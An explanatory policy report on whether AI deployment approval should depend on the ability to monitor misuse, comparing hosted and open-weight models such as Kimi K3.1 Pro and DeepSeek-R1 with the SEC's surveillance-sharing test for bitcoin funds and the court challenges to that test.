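# Making AI deployment approval depend on the ability to monitor misuse

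## What does it mean to make approval depend on monitoring?

A monitoring condition is a rule that lets a company release a product only if someone can observe misuse and act on it. In AI policy, it exists alongside the more familiar demand that a system be hard to misuse in the first place. The best-documented example comes from finance. For years, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept bitcoin funds off the exchanges because it was not satisfied that the exchanges could police manipulation.

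Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 23 October 2026, shows why the difference matters. At first it was available only through the company's apps and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to its servers. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they appeared as promised on the public repository Hugging Face. The same model was now available both as a hosted model, which users reach through its operator's servers, and as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

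The hosted and downloaded versions of Moonshot's model are equally able to help someone break into a hospital's network. But a request to the hosted version passes through Moonshot's machines, where the company can log it, refuse it or close the account behind it. Moonshot can do none of this with a downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that once a model has been downloaded, its developer has no central point from which to see how people use or alter it, and no way to retract it.

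Misuse here means deliberate harmful use by a person. It excludes malfunctions, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake, though the same logs might reveal both. Intrinsic safety means how hard a product is to misuse because of what it is or how its makers built it, whether or not anyone monitors its use.

Moonshot worked on intrinsic safety before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but the model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. The more common method is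 to train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is easier to undo. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who hold the weights can reverse that training or remove the code meant to block harmful uses.

Another Chinese company, DeepSeek, has published figures that separate the model's contribution to safety from that of monitoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the model's own share "intrinsic safety" and describes a "risk control system" around it. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's query with a list of keywords. If something matches, a second model checks the dialogue against written standards and decides whether to retract it. DeepSeek put 1,120 test questions, in Chinese and English, to R1 with and without this system. R1 alone gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 8.5% with the system. Refusals rose from 5.6% to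 27.3%, so safe, substantive answers also fell, from about 69% to 64%. The questions covered topics such as discrimination, privacy and illegal activity, and the results are weak evidence about a skilled attacker. Still, anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the system unless they add a filter themselves, which DeepSeek recommends but has no means of checking.

### Who watches, and what they have to do

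To meet a monitoring condition, an operator must observe misuse, identify the person behind it and stop the harm. An operator can do one of these without the others. DeepSeek's filter observes a conversation and can withdraw an answer, but it doesn't identify the user, who can return under another account. A log that an analyst opens a week after an attack may help the police find the attacker, but it comes too late to stop the harm.

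Three parties could also do the monitoring, and each is well placed to monitor different steps. The developer of a hosted model sees the requests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), that position allows the developer to run "Know Your Customer" checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are, monitor for misuse, and enforce usage policies.

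Cloud hosts, which rent out computers that other people can run models on, become important once a model's weights are public, because large models need large machines. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most people who want to run it will have to rent. The host knows who pays and how many chips they use, and it can end the contract, but it does not ordinarily read what a customer's model writes. The host may also be outside the country that made the rule. TechNode noted that Huawei had already announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own chips.

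Governments see few requests directly and depend on companies to report them. But only a government can make an arrest or compel several companies to hand over records about the same person. Under a rule that merely calls for "monitoring", a developer might therefore notice someone preparing an attack and know only their email address, while the police, who could trace the address, never hear about it.

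### Four forms of the rule

A regulator can combine a monitoring condition with a test of intrinsic safety in several ways.

- Monitoring can be the only test. A regulator might clear any model whose operator logs requests and can cut off abusers, however much help the model itself would give an attacker.
- It can be a requirement on top of a safety test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced models, would issue a certificate after a model passes its tests, and the certificate would also prescribe safety and security measures after release, which could include watching for misuse.
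- It can be an alternative to a safety test. The SEC's approach to bitcoin funds had roughly this shape: an exchange could arrange to get trading and customer data from a suitable market, or show that other means, such as unusual resistance to manipulation, were enough.
- It can work as a dial, with access widening as monitoring improves. A model that is good at finding software flaws might go first to a few security firms whose staff the developer has identified, and to the public once the developer can pick out attackers among ordinary users.

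The choice of form determines the outcome in quite different cases. The table applies if the operator can monitor the hosted version adequately and nobody can monitor the download.

| Form of the rule | Hosted, passes safety test | Hosted, fails safety test | Download, passes safety test | Download, fails safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only test | Release | Release | No release | No release |
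| Added to a safety test | Release | No release | No release | No release |
| Alternative to a safety test | Release | Release | Release | No release |
| Dial | Wide access | Wide access | Little or no access | Little or no access |

All four forms would allow the release of a safe hosted model, and none would allow the general release of a dangerous downloadable one. They differ in the two middle columns. Someone who thinks a regulator should permit open-weight releases of reasonably safe models can accept monitoring as an alternative to passing a safety test, but would find it hard to accept as an additional requirement, because that would rule out every downloadable model. Someone who distrusts monitoring will worry more about a hosted model being sold despite failing its safety test.

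A regulator might want to allow that last case because a model could fail a strict safety test simply by being good at something that both honest and dishonest people want. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that whether what a model does is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that its developers cannot see. Its example is copywriting, which is useful when a company does it for internal communications and harmful when propagandists do it. Measures that block the harmful use tend to block the useful one as well, which the paper calls the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Rather than replacing safety tests with monitoring, the paper recommends risk assessments before release, an intermediate option of release with safeguards, and a fresh assessment when significant new information about a model comes in.

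### Approval before release and penalties afterwards

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a regulator agrees. The usual example in debates about AI is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may go on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses a narrower definition, in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The testing and the veto reinforce each other, since a firm that needs permission will run the tests the regulator wants. A bare duty to report test results, like the one in the 2023 US executive order on AI, falls outside this definition because it gives the regulator no power to refuse.

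The other approach is to let companies release what they like and make them answer for harm later, through lawsuits, fines or orders to withdraw the product. American drug law began close to this approach. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect and remove medicines already on the market, but not block new drugs from being sold. In 1937 a manufacturer shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to get the drug back, but more than 100 people had died by the time they retrieved what was left. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

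Penalties imposed after harm occurs delay nothing, and they leave the judgement about a product to the firm that knows it best. They work badly when the harm is too large for anyone to compensate or when nobody can find the culprit. They are also weaker when a product cannot be recalled. Nobody can collect the downloaded copies of a model the way the FDA's inspectors could collect the 234 gallons that remained.

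A monitoring condition is a form of approval regulation, because the regulator decides before release. But the regulator is largely judging a promise that the operator will keep reading the logs and closing accounts after release. Experience with medicines gives some reason to worry about such promises. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will do further studies once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of these commitments for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 after five years. A monitoring condition therefore needs some way to withdraw approval if monitoring lapses, which is at least possible for a hosted model.

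Carpenter and Ezell doubted in 2024 that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI if applied without changes. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can count them in large samples of patients. AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, and developers or users can alter a model after its approval. A monitoring condition is appealing partly because a regulator who cannot forecast what people will do with a model may still be able to check whether the operator would notice misuse. That question is narrower, but its answer can change just as quickly.

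Carpenter and Ezell stress that many fields combine approval with liability and duties of care, and American politicians have considered doing the same for AI. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give developers a duty of care, obliging them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. OpenAI had just asked Congress for mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

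In July, by contrast, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had promised there would be no "FDA for AI" and said a central licensing agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) noted that he spoke only weeks after the federal government forced Anthropic to pull one of its newest models.

### Why look to securities law

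Securities regulation is a better comparison for AI misuse than medicines or aircraft, the usual comparisons for AI licensing. Market manipulators adapt to the rules, as hackers and fraudsters do, whereas a drug's side effects do not. Securities regulators have long experience with such adaptation. Applicants for bitcoin funds also had little control over bitcoin's intrinsic safety because they could not redesign it, so much depended on whether anyone would detect manipulation. No AI regulator has a record comparable to that of the SEC, which explained its reasoning in writing, applied it to one application after another and eventually had to defend it in court, where it lost.

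In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal task force on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton previously chaired the SEC (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026).

AI monitoring differs most from market surveillance in the material it covers. Market surveillance covers trade records, which consist of a few standard items such as price, quantity, time and account, while AI monitoring covers what people write. When a keyword triggers DeepSeek's filter, another model reviews the conversation, which might concern an illness, a divorce or an unpatented invention. Conversations are also harder to interpret than trades. A run of manipulative trades is itself the offence, whereas a request for code that exploits a software flaw could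 come from a criminal or from someone paid to fix the flaw.

Supporters of a monitoring condition argue that tests before release cannot reveal what a user intends, and that people keep finding ways around a model's built-in safeguards. If an operator watches the service for misuse and can intervene, a regulator can allow a useful but imperfect model that it would otherwise have to refuse.

Opponents reply that the stricter forms of the rule would end open-weight releases. Moonshot defends these releases as a way for more organisations to inspect and secure their own software, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Opponents also object to companies reading private conversations on a large scale, and they doubt that monitoring would catch the most capable misusers, who can switch to an unmonitored model.

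## How did the SEC make bitcoin funds depend on surveillance?

An exchange-traded product (ETP) is a security that trades on a stock exchange and whose price follows that of something else, such as gold, oil or bitcoin. The simplest kind is a trust that owns the asset, with each share a claim on part of its holdings. If the trust holds bitcoin, an investor can use an ordinary brokerage account to invest in bitcoin without joining a cryptocurrency platform or storing a digital key.

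The application that did most to shape the SEC's rule came from the Winklevoss Bitcoin Trust. The SEC described the plan and its reasons for refusing it in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Bats BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action* (2018), which later decisions call the Winklevoss order. Each share would represent 0.01 bitcoin. Large trading firms (authorised participants) could exchange 1,000 bitcoins for a "basket" of 100,000 new shares, or return a basket for 1,000 bitcoins. These swaps keep the share price close to the value of the bitcoins behind each share. If shares cost more than those bitcoins, the firms create and sell shares, and if shares cost less, the firms buy and redeem them. Each business day the trust would value its holdings at the price reached in a 4 p.m. auction on Gemini, a New York bitcoin platform affiliated with the trust's sponsor.

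The shares would trade on BZX, the listing exchange. An American stock exchange is a "self-regulatory organisation", a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own market under the SEC's supervision. To list the trust, BZX had to propose a change to its rules and get the SEC's approval. The legal applicant was therefore the exchange, not the fund, and the exchange would have to police trading in the shares.

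A manipulator can profit from the link between a fund's shares and bitcoin. Someone who already holds a large block of shares can buy bitcoin aggressively on a small market that helps to set its price, wait for the share price to rise, and then sell the shares. They lose a little on the overpriced bitcoin but gain much more on the shares. Someone who has bet against the shares can do the reverse, selling bitcoin to push the price down.

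### A duty to prevent manipulation, and the burden of proving it

Section 6(b)(5) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires an exchange to design its rules to prevent fraud and manipulation and to protect investors and the public. The SEC must approve a proposed rule if it finds that the rule meets the Act's requirements, and must disapprove it otherwise. Under the agency's rules of practice, the exchange bears the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the trading firm Susquehanna, that the SEC's "unquestioning reliance" on an exchange's claims was not enough to justify approval.

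Bitcoin futures, contracts on bitcoin's future price, show how much this starting point mattered. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, had only limited grounds for stopping a new contract once an exchange certified that it complied with the law. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the Cboe Futures Exchange certified theirs on 1 December 2017, and trading in both began by 18 December. By contrast, BZX applied to list the Winklevoss trust in June 2016 and received its final refusal in July 2018.

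The SEC wrote in 2018 that its refusal did not depend on whether bitcoin or blockchain technology had "utility or value as an innovation or an investment", and it repeated this in later orders. It accepted that a fund might be a cheaper and simpler way to own bitcoin. Several members of the public argued that, without a fund, investors would keep using unregulated platforms, where hackers had already stolen large sums. The SEC acknowledged this possible benefit but held that it could not make up for a failure to meet the requirement on manipulation.

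### What a surveillance-sharing agreement has to supply

An exchange can see who trades on its own market. If someone moves an ETP's price by trading bitcoin elsewhere, part of the evidence is in another market's records. A surveillance-sharing agreement gives the exchange access to those records.

The SEC had been asking for such agreements long before bitcoin existed. In 1990 it said that they allowed an exchange to investigate possible violations promptly. In January 1994, when it approved options on certificates representing foreign shares, it called them necessary for detecting and deterring manipulation, and especially important where the evidence was abroad. That June, in the SEC's *Surveillance Sharing Agreements* (1994), a letter to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, agency staff called them "valuable tools". The group is a network through which exchanges pass each other trading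 data, and the SEC treats two members as having an agreement even if they have signed nothing separately. Later orders cite the letter for the features that make an agreement "comprehensive":

- It covers trading activity, clearing activity (the records of how trades were settled) and the identity of customers.
- Each side has a reasonable ability to obtain the information and produce it when the other asks.
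- No law, rule or practice prevents either side from handing it over.

In 1995 the SEC applied the idea to one of the first exchange-traded notes linked to commodities. The exchange listing it had agreements with every futures market that would be used to price the note. In a 1998 release, the SEC let exchanges list whole classes of new products without seeking approval for each one, and said that an agreement covering both the product and its underlying securities should be in place.

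According to the 1998 release, these agreements deter manipulation because they make it possible "to fully investigate a manipulation if it were to occur". They do not let an exchange block a suspicious order on another market. The SEC was therefore treating a duty to prevent manipulation as a duty to make the culprit easy to trace. One economist supporting BZX replied that the penalties for manipulation already deterred it. The SEC answered that nobody can impose a penalty until someone has detected and investigated the conduct. That is persuasive, but tracing deters only people whom a court or regulator can reach.

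BZX also accused the SEC of misrepresenting its past decisions. The SEC approved the first gold trust in 2004, although most gold is traded privately between dealers, with no exchange that could sign a surveillance-sharing agreement. It relied on the depth of that market and an agreement covering gold futures. It later approved silver, platinum, palladium and copper trusts. BZX pointed out that the platinum and palladium approvals of 2009 did not discuss whether the futures markets were significant. The SEC conceded that neither approval expressly discussed surveillance-sharing with such markets, but noted that the applications had named a futures exchange that had traded both metals for about 35 years.

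A harder precedent to explain was the SEC's 2008 approval of trusts holding Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, because the SEC had noted in the approval order that no futures or options traded on those currencies. The SEC replied that currency markets were deep and old, and that regulated banks did most of the trading. Bitcoin in 2018 had none of these features, so this was a fair reason for treating it differently. But the SEC had still once accepted the character of a market and its participants in place of the usual agreement with a futures market.

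### What counts as a market of significant size

SEC staff first refused the Winklevoss trust in March 2017, because BZX had no agreement with a significant, regulated market for bitcoin or its derivatives. BZX appealed to the commissioners. In July 2018 they set the staff's decision aside, considered the application afresh and refused it again, by a vote of 3–1 according to the law firm Hunton. Their main addition was a definition. A "market of significant size" includes any market, or group of markets, that meets two conditions:

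1. There is a reasonable likelihood that anyone trying to manipulate the ETP would also have to trade there to succeed.
2. Trading in the ETP is unlikely to be the main influence on prices there.

The first condition describes a chokepoint, a service that a misuser has to use and where someone can see or stop the misuse. An exchange could sign agreements with several platforms and still learn nothing about a manipulator who used another. The second condition matters because if trading in the fund drives prices on the other market, those prices are no longer an independent check on the fund's price.

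Gemini had signed an agreement with BZX, but the SEC found no evidence that it met either condition. BZX had said the daily auction averaged 1,200 bitcoins, but the SEC used figures from Gemini's website to calculate an average of 178 on business days in the month to 31 March 2018, and a median of 85 over three months. Creating one basket of shares would take 1,000 bitcoins, so a single large order from the fund could overwhelm the auction that was supposed to set the fund's value.

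The other market also had to be regulated. New York's financial regulator supervised Gemini's capital, cybersecurity and checks against money laundering. But the SEC found no evidence that any authority reviewed Gemini's trading rules or examined its trading operations, as the SEC does for stock exchanges. Most bitcoin trading happened overseas with even less oversight, and no platform where people could buy bitcoin directly was a member of the Intermarket Surveillance Group.

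That left futures, which traded on CME. CME was regulated and belonged to the group, so BZX could get its data. The SEC still had to consider whether a manipulator would have to trade there. Its reasoning relied on arbitrage, which means buying where the price is low and selling where it is high. If someone pushes up the spot price (the price of bitcoin bought outright) and futures prices don't move, arbitrageurs will sell bitcoin and buy futures until the gap closes. To keep the spot price high, the manipulator must push up futures prices too, and CME will then have a record of who they are.

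This works only if futures prices tend to move first and spot prices follow. If spot prices lead, futures traders will copy the manipulated price, and the manipulator doesn't need an account at CME. Economists test for this by checking whether changes in one price help predict later changes in the other. From 2020 the SEC treated such evidence as central to the first condition. It found the results mixed, which was not enough because the exchanges had the burden of proof.

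In 2018 nobody had offered evidence of this kind, and the SEC had little besides trading volumes to consider. Median daily volume through late April was 9,180 bitcoins on CME and 5,440 on the Cboe Futures Exchange. The SEC said it could not compare these figures with the spot market because there was no reliable data on that market's size. BZX therefore had to show that futures were significant relative to a market no one could reliably measure. The SEC added that it would not automatically approve a bitcoin fund even if futures trading reached significant size.

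### Following one trader

If the SEC had approved the Winklevoss trust, a share would have been worth about $77 in early February 2018, when bitcoin cost $7,700. Suppose a trader bought 200,000 shares over several weeks for $15.4 million, then one afternoon bid for 150 bitcoins in the Gemini auction, more than usually traded there, and raised the price by 2%. BZX's closing auction ran at the same time, and BZX expected the two prices to converge. If the shares also rose by 2%, the trader could sell them all at the close and make $308,000 on the shares, after overpaying by about $23,000 for the bitcoins.

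BZX's computers flag the large sale. To prove manipulation, the exchange has to link the seller of the shares to the buyer of the bitcoins. Whether it can depends on where the trader bought the bitcoins.

| Where the trader pushed the price | Evidence BZX could seek | Who holds it | Would it identify the trader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the trust | Orders and trades in the shares | BZX, and other exchanges in the surveillance group | Yes |
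| Gemini's auction | Bids, trades and customer identity | Gemini, under its agreement with BZX | Yes |
| Bitcoin futures on CME | Trading, clearing and customer records | CME, through the surveillance group | Yes |
| Unregulated platform abroad | Public prices and blockchain records | Nobody with a duty to answer BZX | Probably not |

In the Gemini case, BZX asks for the auction records and finds the same customer on both sides of the scheme. It can discipline any of its members who took part and pass the file to the authorities.

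Now suppose the trader bought the bitcoins on an overseas platform with no agreement, and arbitrage carried the higher price to New York. BZX can see the price jump and read the blockchain, the public ledger of bitcoin transfers, but the ledger shows only coded addresses and does not distinguish trades from other payments. Rules requiring market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell the shares) to disclose their own bitcoin dealings won't help unless the trader is one of them. The SEC noted that even a fully public list of orders could not show in real time which bids were genuine. BZX therefore cannot tell whether a customer who sold at a very good moment was a manipulator or was lucky.

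If the foreign scheme could not succeed without a purchase of CME futures, BZX could identify the trader through CME, even without the foreign platform's cooperation. This is why the SEC cared so much about the first condition. It offered a way to approve a fund whose underlying market was mostly beyond American reach, provided that every profitable scheme left evidence BZX could obtain.

### Proving that bitcoin resists manipulation

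BZX argued that it should not need a significant market. It read the staff's 2017 decision as making surveillance-sharing the only way to satisfy the Act and as demanding, in effect, an asset that nobody could manipulate. The commissioners denied both points. They wrote that BZX would not have needed surveillance-sharing agreements if it had shown that bitcoin was "inherently resistant" to fraud and manipulation. This resistance route depended on the properties of the asset and its market rather than on who monitored it. Every later order discussed below kept the route open in principle.

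BZX argued mostly that liquidity and arbitrage made bitcoin's price hard to manipulate. Bitcoin traded around the clock on many platforms, and private dealers could absorb large orders. Anyone who pushed up the price on one platform would attract arbitrageurs from all the others, so a manipulator would have to move the price worldwide, which would be ruinously expensive. The SEC rejected this argument for several reasons.

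BZX supplied no figures on how well arbitrage worked, such as how closely prices matched across the world or how quickly gaps closed. One letter claimed that price differences among four dollar-based platforms generally disappeared in under a minute, but Gemini was not among the four. Another reported that bitcoin often cost noticeably more in Chinese yuan than in dollars, and that the gaps persisted.

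The argument also supported the opposite conclusion. BZX said that no one was likely to build up a dominant sum on one platform, because arbitrageurs had to spread their money across many. But a manipulator could put all their money on a single platform, where each arbitrageur would have only a fraction of theirs.

The trust would have created a closing price to attack, at 4 p.m. each day on Gemini, even though bitcoin's round-the-clock trading was supposed to mean that there was none. This would have made manipulation more attractive than before. Gemini's past prices had stayed close to those elsewhere, but the SEC observed that they could not be used to predict how the auction would behave once a fund's value depended on it.

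Large holders could also overwhelm the arbitrageurs. One commenter estimated that fewer than 1,000 people owned half of all bitcoins. An economist who wrote a report in favour of a similar fund accepted that a small group of early adopters probably held a large share. BZX had explained why it would be hard to buy a dominant position, but not what would happen if someone already had one.

The SEC also cited evidence that people had manipulated bitcoin. A 2018 paper by the finance scholars John Griffin and Amin Shams analysed blockchain records of Tether, a digital token whose issuer claimed to back it with US dollars. They concluded that entities linked to one trading platform had used new Tether to buy bitcoin when its price fell. The periods of heaviest Tether flows were associated with half of bitcoin's compounded return between March 2017 and March 2018. Another paper found no such effect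 on returns, but it used only daily prices, and Griffin and Shams had found the largest effects within three to twelve hours. The SEC said it would have reached the same conclusion without these studies, because BZX had not made its case.

BZX's evidence that the market was maturing included the first bitcoin swap on a regulated American platform, which TeraExchange announced in 2014. The CFTC had since found that TeraExchange arranged offsetting "wash" trades, in which nothing really changes hands, and then issued a press release to give the impression of real activity.

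### How the standard developed after 2018

In August 2018 SEC staff refused nine more funds, sponsored by GraniteShares, ProShares and Direxion, that would have held bitcoin futures instead of bitcoin. The GraniteShares decision, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2018), applied the Winklevoss test to these futures funds as well. Median daily volume on CME had by then risen to 14,185 bitcoins. GraniteShares argued that bitcoin futures had traded more by value over two months than the freight futures behind a shipping fund the SEC had already approved.

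Staff replied that volume alone did not make a market significant, and that two months was too short a sample. Freight futures had traded for at least a dozen years before the shipping fund applied. Corn futures began trading in 1877, and the first fund based on them won approval in 2010. By contrast, BZX had filed the GraniteShares application less than a month after bitcoin futures began trading. It also did not answer the SEC's questions about whether the market was significant. The commissioners took up the August decisions for review, and that review was still pending in February 2020.

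Sponsors then tried to show that part of the bitcoin market was resistant to manipulation, even if the whole was not. In 2019 Bitwise argued that there was a "real" market separate from the one full of fake trades, and that its fund would use only prices from the real one. The SEC refused to approve the fund. Wilshire Phoenix proposed a fund that would shift between bitcoin and US Treasury bills and take its bitcoin price from a CME reference rate, which drew on a few chosen platforms.

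The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) rejected that plan too and was more explicit about when resistance to manipulation could replace surveillance-sharing. The resistance had to be "novel and beyond" the protections of ordinary commodity and stock markets. The SEC had long required surveillance-sharing even for options on US-listed stocks, whose markets it supervised directly, so it reasoned that an asset only as hard to manipulate as a large American company's shares would not qualify. It also found that NYSE Arca, the listing exchange, had not shown that it had an agreement with the chosen platforms or that a manipulator would be reasonably likely to trade CME futures.

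This made it very hard for a sponsor to win approval by arguing that bitcoin resisted manipulation. A sponsor could choose better prices or average them over a longer period, but it could not give bitcoin a protection that no other market had. The SEC had a consistent reason for this standard, since a lower one would have treated bitcoin more leniently than stocks. None of the applicants in these cases met it, so in practice their chance of approval depended on the futures market.

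The first American funds linked to bitcoin futures began trading in October 2021. In November the SEC refused a VanEck fund that would have held bitcoin directly, so investors still could not buy a fund that owned bitcoin. Fortune (2021) described the refusal as the first such ruling since the futures funds had launched. According to the cover letter to the SEC's *Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2021), staff made the decision under authority delegated by the commissioners.

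BZX applied again to list VanEck's fund in June 2022. The fund's price would combine trades on five platforms, dividing the hour before 4 p.m. into 20 three-minute periods so that a brief burst of buying would have little effect. BZX said that this fund met the test by both routes. It also said that the SEC had to approve the fund because the agency had already approved funds holding CME futures.

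The SEC (2023) rejected BZX's proposal in March 2023. It listed seven possible sources of manipulation that BZX had not sufficiently contested, including wash trades, hacking, dominant holders and the use of tokens such as Tether. It also rejected the main argument used since 2016. The SEC now said that even if arbitrage between bitcoin platforms were efficient, surveillance-sharing would still be necessary, because American stock markets are "deep, liquid, and highly interconnected" and options on their shares still depend on it.

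The SEC said it was not comparing the investment quality of the two kinds of fund. Commissioner Hester Peirce had been dissenting from the refusals since 2018. In August 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for Grayscale, another sponsor that had argued the SEC could not treat the two kinds differently.

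## What did critics and courts find wrong with the SEC's test?

Commissioner Hester Peirce cast the only dissenting vote when the SEC rejected the Winklevoss trust in July 2018, and she dissented again when it rejected the Wilshire Phoenix fund in February 2020. She thought the SEC was examining the wrong market and holding bitcoin to a standard it applied to nothing else. The court that overruled the SEC in 2023 did so on the narrower ground that the SEC had approved funds that held bitcoin futures but could not explain why a fund that held bitcoin was different.

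### The exchange's rules and the bitcoin market

The Securities Exchange Act says that "the rules of the exchange" must be designed to prevent manipulation. In her *Dissent of Commissioner Hester M. Peirce to Release No. 34-83723* (2018), Peirce took that phrase literally. BZX's rules set conditions for listing the trust's shares, restricted market makers in the shares, gave BZX access to their trading records and let it halt trading. Peirce thought these rules were enough to approve the trust. The Act does not mention the market for a fund's holdings, and she thought the SEC should never have examined such markets, even for other commodities.

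The majority answered that BZX could not deter manipulation it had no means of investigating. Peirce's reading fits the wording of the Act, but a rule about BZX's own market makers may not affect someone who moves the share price by trading bitcoin elsewhere.

Peirce also accused the majority of "merit regulation", which means deciding whether an investment is good enough for the public instead of ensuring that buyers have accurate information. Much of the 2018 order concerned bitcoin's large holders, its history of manipulation and the lack of oversight of its trading platforms. She cited a letter in which a law firm imagined the same treatment for ordinary companies. In that scenario, if the SEC thought an industry was prone to misconduct, it could keep a company in that industry off the stock exchange until the exchange had information-sharing agreements with whoever policed the industry.

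The majority had written that bitcoin's value as an investment played no part in its decision. That is a fair description of the test, since a worthless asset with a large, well-policed futures market could have passed. Peirce was more persuasive about how investors would understand an approval. If the SEC studies a market at length before giving its approval, people may assume it has certified the market as sound.

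### A standard that few funds could have met

By 2020 Peirce had concluded that no bitcoin fund would ever satisfy the majority. Her *Dissenting Statement of Hester M. Peirce in Response to Release No. 34-88284* compared the standard to a mirage that tempts applicants to keep spending money. She reviewed the SEC's approvals of other commodity funds and found none in which it had determined whether a futures market was significant compared with the market for the commodity itself. In 2006 the SEC approved a commodity index fund linked to a futures market that had no trading at the time. The same year it approved an oil fund, although the listing exchange had said that most of the markets involved might be "effectively unregulated". The SEC asked only that the exchange arrange to share information with any market where oil derivatives traded.

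The SEC had conceded some of this when it refused GraniteShares in 2018, saying that its older orders "did not explicitly undertake an analysis" of significance. It maintained that the analysis was implicit because exchanges had reported trading volumes in their applications. But the same order rejected GraniteShares partly because volume alone was not enough to show significance. The SEC had also never asked, before bitcoin, whether futures prices moved ahead of spot prices, a question it now treated as central. Peirce suggested that the SEC check how many of the funds it had already approved would pass the test.

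The majority had a better reply, which was that the other futures markets were older than bitcoin's. Peirce answered that if the 133-year wait for corn was the model, only today's investors' grandchildren would be able to buy a bitcoin fund. A market's age is some evidence of how it behaves, but the Act doesn't mention age, and the SEC never said how many years would be enough.

Peirce also argued that NYSE Arca, the exchange applying in 2020, already had a way to get evidence from bitcoin platforms. CME calculated the settlement price of its futures from trades on a few platforms, which had to agree to share data with CME and cooperate with regulators. CME had removed two platforms for failing to comply. NYSE Arca could ask CME for what it learned, because both belonged to the Intermarket Surveillance Group. The majority held that NYSE Arca had not shown that it had an agreement with the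 platforms, and that the platforms were not regulated well enough for such an agreement to count. The arrangement Peirce described would have covered some of the platforms where manipulation might begin, unlike an agreement covering only CME's own futures, but a manipulator could still have used a platform outside it.

Peirce thought that refusing the funds also made the market worse. The firms that create and redeem a fund's shares can buy bitcoin wherever it is cheapest, which narrows price gaps between platforms. Large investors would press platforms to improve security and would be more likely to notice manipulation. In her view, the SEC was waiting for the market to mature while keeping out the firms and investors that would have helped it mature.

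The majority thought no such benefit could outweigh the Act's requirement on manipulation. In any case, refusing the funds may have slowed the arrival of large investors, but it did not prevent it. Trading in CME's bitcoin futures grew from $737 million in December 2017 to $44.6 billion in December 2021, while the SEC was refusing every fund that held bitcoin.

### How the futures funds undid the SEC's case

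Grayscale's bitcoin trust already existed when NYSE Arca applied to list it, and it owned 3.4% of all bitcoins. Without a listing, the trust could not continuously create and redeem shares, and its shares sold for as much as 30% less than the bitcoins behind them. Grayscale estimated that this was costing its investors more than $4 billion. The SEC refused the listing in an order published in July 2022. It had just approved two funds that held CME bitcoin futures, Teucrium's in April and Valkyrie's in May.

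On 29 August 2023, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the refusal. Judge Rao's opinion in *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023) applied a basic rule of administrative law, that an agency must treat like cases alike unless it gives a good reason not to. The court had to decide whether the funds were alike in the ways that mattered to the SEC's test, and whether the SEC had explained why it treated them differently.

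Several facts suggested that Grayscale's fund was similar to the bitcoin futures funds the SEC had approved. Grayscale had evidence that bitcoin's spot price and the price of CME futures were 99.9% correlated, and the SEC did not dispute the figure. CME bases the futures' settlement price on data from six platforms, and four of them also supplied data for the index Grayscale used to value its bitcoins. The exchanges listing the three funds had identical surveillance-sharing agreements with CME. When the SEC approved the futures funds, it said that CME's surveillance could be relied on to detect the effects of manipulation even if the manipulator traded somewhere else.

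The SEC based the distinction on what the funds owned. It had excused the futures funds from showing that a manipulator would have to trade on CME, because everything they held traded there. Grayscale had to show this because its bitcoins did not trade on CME. Rao wrote that the SEC never explained why this difference would affect CME's ability to detect fraud. The SEC had also called evidence about which price moved first "unnecessary" for the futures funds and "central" for Grayscale.

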